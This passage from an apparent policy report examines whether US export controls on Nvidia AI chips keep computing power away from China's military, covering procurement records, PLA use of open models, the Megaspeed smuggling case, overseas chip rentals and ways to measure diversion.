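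A better-documented purchase came to light in November 2026. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* found that Northwestern Polytechnical University had paid a Chinese reseller 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) for two H200s. The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing on H200s and other Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that the university obtained the chips but weak evidence of military use, because the two it bought were for the management school. The case is a failure to enforce a ban on a known military institution rather than an example of a civilian user turning military, since the university does missile research and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

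An earlier Bloomberg article, *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, found at least seven universities with military ties that were seeking H200s. It was unclear whether any of them had obtained the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) starts from universities and research institutes instead of military units. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that these institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, enough to fill seven ordinary AI servers. The purposes stated in its examples were civilian, such as medical AI. In one example, very like the ship team's, Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two data-centre chips and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal by remote control.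 C4ADS was concerned because the university had supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence company.

That tie is a good reason to ask the university questions. But the university had not yet awarded the contract, and C4ADS gives no evidence that anyone planned to use the chips for warships. Similarly, WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) draws on 54 records of Tsinghua's purchases of advanced Nvidia chips over seven months, and Tsinghua also won its seven PLA contracts, but nobody has published evidence that any of the chips were used for those contracts.

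Scientific papers are better evidence of use, because authors often name the hardware that ran their experiments. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that at least 34 papers from China's main nuclear weapons institute mentioned American chips. A New York Times investigation in 2024 drew on work by C4ADS (2024), which had identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips in more than 100,000 procurement documents. According to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, the investigation found that buyers had used banned chips in research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. These users were military or close to it, so the papers are evidence that armed forces use American chips, but not that civilian users pass them on.

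It is hardest to establish whether the PLA gained much. Nvidia told Bloomberg that China's armed forces have plenty of domestic chips and would not depend on so few used processors. The quantities do tend to be small. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that many records concern a single server with eight chips, or rented time.

But a small number of chips can be enough to adapt a model that somebody else has trained. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to use with two Chinese language models. The larger model has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s, so sixteen leave plenty of memory for further training. Nvidia's point about quantity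 is therefore weaker than it sounds. Its point about Chinese alternatives is more serious, because the PLA gains little from an American chip if a domestic one would have been good enough.

### Military work on open models

A military laboratory can obtain a published model without buying anything or deceiving anyone. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that they had trained further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. It was meant to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker used Llama 2 in a separate study on jamming enemy electronics from the air.

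These papers establish that people working for the PLA obtained and used a civilian American model, but they offer little evidence that the PLA gained from it. ChatBIT's developers claimed that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether any unit had adopted it. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company told reporters that the PLA's use was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

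PLA units have since turned to Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick cite an August 2025 request for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek's model in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. These requests are again mostly evidence that units wanted the models, although a unit would have little trouble obtaining a model that anyone can download. The 70-billion-parameter model in the May 2025 request was probably one that DeepSeek had built on a later version of Llama.

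According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so the base rate depends heavily on what counts as reaching an armed force. If a download counts, nearly every Chinese developer that publishes a capable model may have reached the PLA without signing a contract or knowing about it. The rate could be far lower if only a deliberate sale or transfer counts.

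#### The claims about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in PLA and defence industry procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond to reporters' questions.

The records support part of this. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents within six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. But the contractors it describes are defence companies that build the tools, and they don't need DeepSeek's help because the models are public. The government has not published a contract with DeepSeek itself or evidence that the company's engineers had worked on a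 military system, either of which would support the word "willingly".

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Howard Lutnick about documents that the committee had obtained from Nvidia (Nellis 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Moolenaar said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help, but accepted that there had been no public sign of military use when it did so. If he is right on both points, Nvidia could have checked its customer carefully and still have helped the PLA.

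Beijing usually answers such reports in general terms. When The Wire China asked about Chinese suppliers with military customers, an embassy spokesman repeated the complaint that Washington defines national security too broadly, and did not discuss particular contracts.

### Why these records do not give a rate

Nearly all of these studies start with a military buyer or a legally restricted chip and work backwards to the supplier. This creates a selection problem, because laboratories without a military customer never appear in the procurement records. Suppose researchers find 200 civilian laboratories with PLA contracts. That would be a fifth of the laboratories doing similar work if China has 1,000 of them, but only 1 per cent if it has 20,000, and the procurement records would look the same in both cases.

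A larger collection of notices would identify more military suppliers but would still contain no information about laboratories that do not supply armed forces. It therefore would not show how often civilian access reaches armed forces. C4ADS had more than 100,000 documents in 2024 and found 12 buyers, but dividing 12 by the number of documents would not give a rate among users, because the number of documents is not the number of users.

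The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) searched procurement records for each of the more than 120 companies on Nvidia's public list of partners in China. At least 23 of them, or nearly a fifth, had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List or other military-linked buyers.

This is the closest published figure to a rate, but it does not measure diversion. Some of the bids did not include Nvidia products, and the records do not show that the suppliers delivered. Many of the buyers were universities, which also need computers for teaching. Nvidia adds that companies are free to join its partner network, and that joining does not mean they receive its products. Resellers also have far more customers than a research laboratory does, so a larger share of them will have at least one military customer. The figure could also be too low, because the records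 would not include secret contracts or former partners that had left the list. A fifth is a reasonable estimate of how many of these resellers openly do business with such buyers, but it should not be used as an estimate for university teams that rent chips.

### Suppliers to other armed forces

AI companies outside China also have military customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the French developer Mistral had announced a partnership with the defence company Helsing that February. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes American firms marketing commercial AI models to armed forces for intelligence and targeting.

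This is a problem for a rule that treats any tie to an armed force as a warning. A Chinese supplier applying the same rule to American customers would have to refuse most of the leading developers, even for projects on medicine or weather. Because most large AI companies have such ties, the ties do little to identify a dangerous request. In practice, a rule based on affiliation separates one country's armed forces from another's, and its users should defend it on those grounds.

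Defenders reply that American companies can refuse military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. A Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse publicly. This difference is real and supports the view of fusion as a command system, but the procurement records cannot confirm that view. A supplier also cannot infer from the difference how often the Chinese state uses its power to compel companies.

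The procurement studies do not favour simply lengthening American sanctions lists. McFaul and colleagues found that most of the private firms and research institutions in their data were not on those lists, but they warn that blanket restrictions could end useful research partnerships. In CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick sees momentum in Washington towards "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

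Khlaaf and colleagues think that limits on computing power and on publishing model weights do little to stop military use, partly because small models trained for one military task can work better than large general ones. They would instead control the data, and keep personal information out of commercial models so that nobody can use it to find people to attack. For a ship detector, the equivalent would be to control labelled pictures of warships.

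### A study that would settle it

A proper estimate would start with a sample of users who were given access and follow their projects for ten years. BIS could draw 1,000 foreign users at random from those it approved in one year, and a cloud company could do the same with its customers. Researchers would record separately whether an armed force sought each project's results, obtained them, used them, and could do something new because of them. They would also have to decide at the start whether a download of published weights counts.

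A sample of that size would be informative even if transfers were rare. If 20 of the 1,000 projects reached an armed force, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. If none did, the rate would probably be below 0.4 per cent. The study would also give separate rates for universities, companies and countries, though with wider margins of error. To learn whether the transfers depended on foreign access, researchers would also need to follow similar teams without it.

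Nobody has published a study like this, probably for several reasons. American law keeps licence applications confidential, and cloud companies treat customer records as trade secrets. BIS's own visits are a poor substitute, because it tends to pick riskier buyers and its inspectors mostly count machines. Military use is often secret, and an agency whose rules change every few months may find it hard to plan over ten years. Officials may also not want the answer, since a high rate would embarrass those who granted the licences and a low rate would weaken the case for requiring them.

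Researchers could do a cheaper version with public records by listing the AI laboratories at China's civilian universities in 2023, drawing 300 at random, and searching later procurement notices for each one. They would have to save the notices as they appeared, since the PLA's requests from 2023 and 2024 have already gone offline. The study would miss secret contracts and downloads of published models, so its result would be a minimum.

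## Whether refusal keeps the capability away

If BIS refused the ship team its 1,000 H100s, the team could still rent chips elsewhere, buy smuggled ones, make do with Chinese ones, or adapt a published model. The refusal might then achieve little, even if BIS was right that the team was working for a navy. How much a refusal achieves depends on what these alternatives can supply, at what price and how soon.

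### Rented chips

Import figures soon reflected the growth of Chinese rentals abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly rose up the list of chip importers as US controls tightened.

In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Noah Tan (2026) describes some of the deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, 45 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Tan called such rentals perfectly legal in May 2026, but BIS now says that some of them were never legal.

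Tan reports an argument that individual rentals are too small to matter much. On this view, INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This seems to underestimate such rentals. If all 2,300 of INF Tech's chips were B200s, they had the rated speed of about 5,200 H100s, enough to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. The largest runs of 2026 need far more computing power, but V3 competed with leading American models when it came out.

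### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the unit as a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100.

According to Epoch AI, indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of the computing power China obtained legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips could then make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half of all the AI computing in China, and the median estimate would be about a third.

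The low end of Epoch AI's range is close to the documented cases, though the indictments and news reports behind them can be wrong. The rest of the range depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gave a similarly wide earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty to BIS's enforcement budget, which had shrunk in real terms.

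Court cases confirm that smuggling happens but reveal little about its total size. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that US prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations. In a recent case, police arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 10,000 chips, or 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

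### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents chips to Chinese companies and is also suspected of smuggling them. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* names Alibaba as Megaspeed's largest customer and says Alibaba subsidiaries lent the company money.

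Many companies thought they could legally rent chips in Malaysia to Alibaba, but sending the same chips to China without a licence was plainly illegal. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Officials wondered whether someone would ship it elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, a summary of a New York Times investigation.

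In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and in December 2025 it said its own review had found no evidence of diversion.

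BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, and notes that BIS does not say any diversion occurred. A week earlier, the Commerce and Justice Departments had promised to act against any criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. The government has acted on suspicion, and as of early December had not published a finding that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

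Most of the publicity was about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November after press reports of two affairs, one of them with Alice Huang (no relation), according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. US intelligence reportedly suspects her of spying for China. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Beijing denies this and that Reuters could not verify it. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets were compromised, and its board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). None of this is evidence of where the chips went, but it added to the political pressure on the Commerce Department. A Senate committee has called Howard Lutnick to testify in December, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської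 компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026).

Even if Megaspeed never smuggled a chip, it rented Chinese companies hardware that they could not buy. The smuggling allegation matters for the criminal case, but the rentals alone show that US controls left a large gap.

### What Malaysia knows about its data centres

Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, and its trade ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the ministry is checking with customs whether any chips left the country anyway. A day earlier, the trade minister had said he had no plans to investigate the company, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

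The minister also announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to introduce a bill in 2027 and that the chip disclosure rule would cover only chips under US export controls. The ministry does not yet know who the data centres' Chinese customers are. Many operators have confidentiality agreements, and those that only lease out space and power may not know who uses the machines.

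Electricity figures would not fill the gap. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a view that power use alone cannot show how many chips are in a building. The figures could still reveal a large mismatch, such as a centre that had imported 10,000 chips but used almost no power.

### Chinese chips and open models

China also makes its own AI chips, though not enough of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the shortfall to US controls on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production expensive, and to unstable, poorly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but to train on domestic ones at a higher cost when they have to.

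A developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists this among the workarounds that American officials underestimated when they set earlier thresholds.

Jensen Huang argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies to improve. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* cites his claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Huang had an obvious interest in ending the controls. The fall is also weak evidence of the quality of Chinese chips, because the US government had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Beijing's reluctance to admit licensed H200s fits his argument better, since Chinese officials seem willing to give up some computing power now to protect their own industry.

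Published models are the easiest substitute, and the ship team would probably start from an open image model anyway. Chinese models can also replace American ones for some tasks that worry governments more. Kimi K2.7 did so in Anthropic's tests after the June 2026 order.

### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to using less computing power in training than the leading closed models. A month later Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far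 more to research.

Such statements are fairly good evidence of a real shortage, because companies that sell models have little to gain from admitting that their products are behind. They can also be excuses, or appeals for government support.

Much more AI computing power is also installed in the United States than in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The sample covered only a minority of the world's AI machines, and the paper counted machines by location, so a cluster that Alibaba rents in Johor would count as Malaysian.

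The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so open models lag by a similar amount. The comparison covers only released models, so the true gap may be wider now that American companies keep some of their strongest models for selected partners.

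### Two explanations for a small lag

A short lag might mean that the controls leak. It might also mean that they work but Chinese developers have found more efficient methods.

Suppose the leading American developer has 100 units of effective computing, and bigger machines and better methods together increase that tenfold each year. A Chinese developer six months behind then has about 32 units, because effective computing grows about 3.2-fold in half a year.

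If the controls leak, the developer may be six months behind the leader with 32 units of compute, 24 of them from rented and smuggled chips. Closing those routes would leave it with eight units and put it about 13 months behind. If the controls do not leak, the developer may have only eight units but get four times as much work out of each. It would still be six months behind, but there would be no leak to close. In that case the controls would be having a large effect that is not visible in the lag, because the developer would overtake the leader if it could buy 100 units.

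Outsiders would need to know how much computing went into each model to tell the two apart. DeepSeek has published figures for some training runs, but nobody outside the company can verify them, and they leave out earlier experiments. Copying other models' answers makes the distinction harder to draw, because it lets a developer shorten the lag without more chips or better methods of its own. The lag also reflects only a developer's best model. If Lin is right, much of the shortage's effect is on how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run.

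### Which military uses need so much computing

Many military AI systems need very little computing to train. Take a detector that uses 2 × 10^11 operations to examine one satellite image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image. With a million images, each used 100 times, the total is:

3 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 100 = 6 × 10^19 operations.

One H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could train the detector in about 42 hours. A gaming card with a sixth of the speed would take ten days. The team would want to run many trials, but 64 H100s could complete 250 of them in about a week. A data centre at the November rule's threshold could train about 38,000 such detectors in 90 days.

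Guidance systems are usually small too, because they must run on a processor that fits inside a missile or drone. Cruise missiles were matching camera images to stored pictures in the 1980s, long before modern AI. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site, whereas rented computing is enough for intelligence analysis and for training frontier models. But a developer can train a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia and then run it on a weapon's own chips.

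Intelligence analysis needs a general language model but may not need many chips to run it. A model with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to read each token, or fragment of a word. Reading a million documents of 2,000 tokens each would take 2.8 × 10^20 operations, which eight H100s could do in a day. The small numbers of chips in Chinese military procurement records are therefore compatible with serious use.

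Frontier-scale computing matters most for training the best general models. A military service might want one to find software flaws, write code or help with weapons research. A few months' delay could be valuable in cybersecurity, since defenders can use the time to repair their systems. It would do little to protect a destroyer from detection, because any competent team could already train a ship detector without frontier-scale computing.

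A quantity threshold is therefore a reasonable way to slow the training of large general models, but a poor way to stop targeting systems. Lowering it enough to cover the training of a detector would mean licensing single servers, and most applicants would be harmless. For the ship team, a refusal would hardly delay the ordinary detector, but it might delay the large model of satellite imagery. If the team could only get 1,000 chips that ran a third as fast, three months of training would become nine.

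### Refusing or watching

A supplier that refuses a customer also loses the ability to observe it or threaten to cut it off. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. That information might show how capable Chinese customers' models are. Washington could also threaten to ban access later, though Tan reports the argument that it can use that threat only once. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

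This argument is weaker for the rentals that took place. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can collect less information there. The Malaysian ministry did not know who the customers were, and some operators may not have known either. Chinese companies got the computing power, and the American government learned little about them.

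Supporters of refusal add that by serving a customer, the supplier helps it build the capability that the supplier is monitoring. At the same 40 per cent of rated speed, Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly three times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the operator ended the contract on day 91, Tencent would keep the trained model. Supporters also argue that closing off rentals would make American chip licences more valuable in negotiations with Beijing.

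The case for monitored service is therefore stronger for running models than for training them. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips needs them every day, so it has reason to take a threat to cut it off seriously, whereas a company that has finished a training run can keep the model even if it loses access. The November rule treats both uses the same, but BIS could distinguish between them when it decides licences case by case. Licensing would also give BIS some of the information that ChinaTalk says the government needs even if it does not intend to obstruct the users.

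### What to look for in 2027

BIS says the November rule should prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the agency has not explained how it will measure success. Several developments over the next year would help outsiders judge whether the rule works.

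By 17 February 2027, operators that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must have licences to continue. If BIS approves most of these rentals, it will know more about them, but Chinese companies will have about as much computing as before. If it refuses them and the contracts end, the rule will have directly reduced those companies' access to computing. Tencent's arrangement in Japan is large enough that a change to it would probably become public.

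Customers might also move. Tan expected that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. If chip imports fall in Malaysia and rise by a similar amount in a country outside the five that now need licences, the trade has probably just moved there.

A Malaysian data centre called A201 is due to open in 2027 and, according to the New York Times, will supply a Chinese technology company. Whether it opens for that customer, and under what licence, will be a good test of enforcement. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may use import restrictions and Entity List designations against evasion that a country tolerates. But Washington previously kept DeepSeek and more than 100 other flagged companies off the Entity List to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US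 blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Prices may be more informative than the lag between models. If the rule makes computing scarcer for Chinese companies, the hourly price of renting an H100 should rise in China relative to other countries. A stable price gap would suggest that smuggled chips, domestic chips or new rentals had replaced the computing the rule took away.
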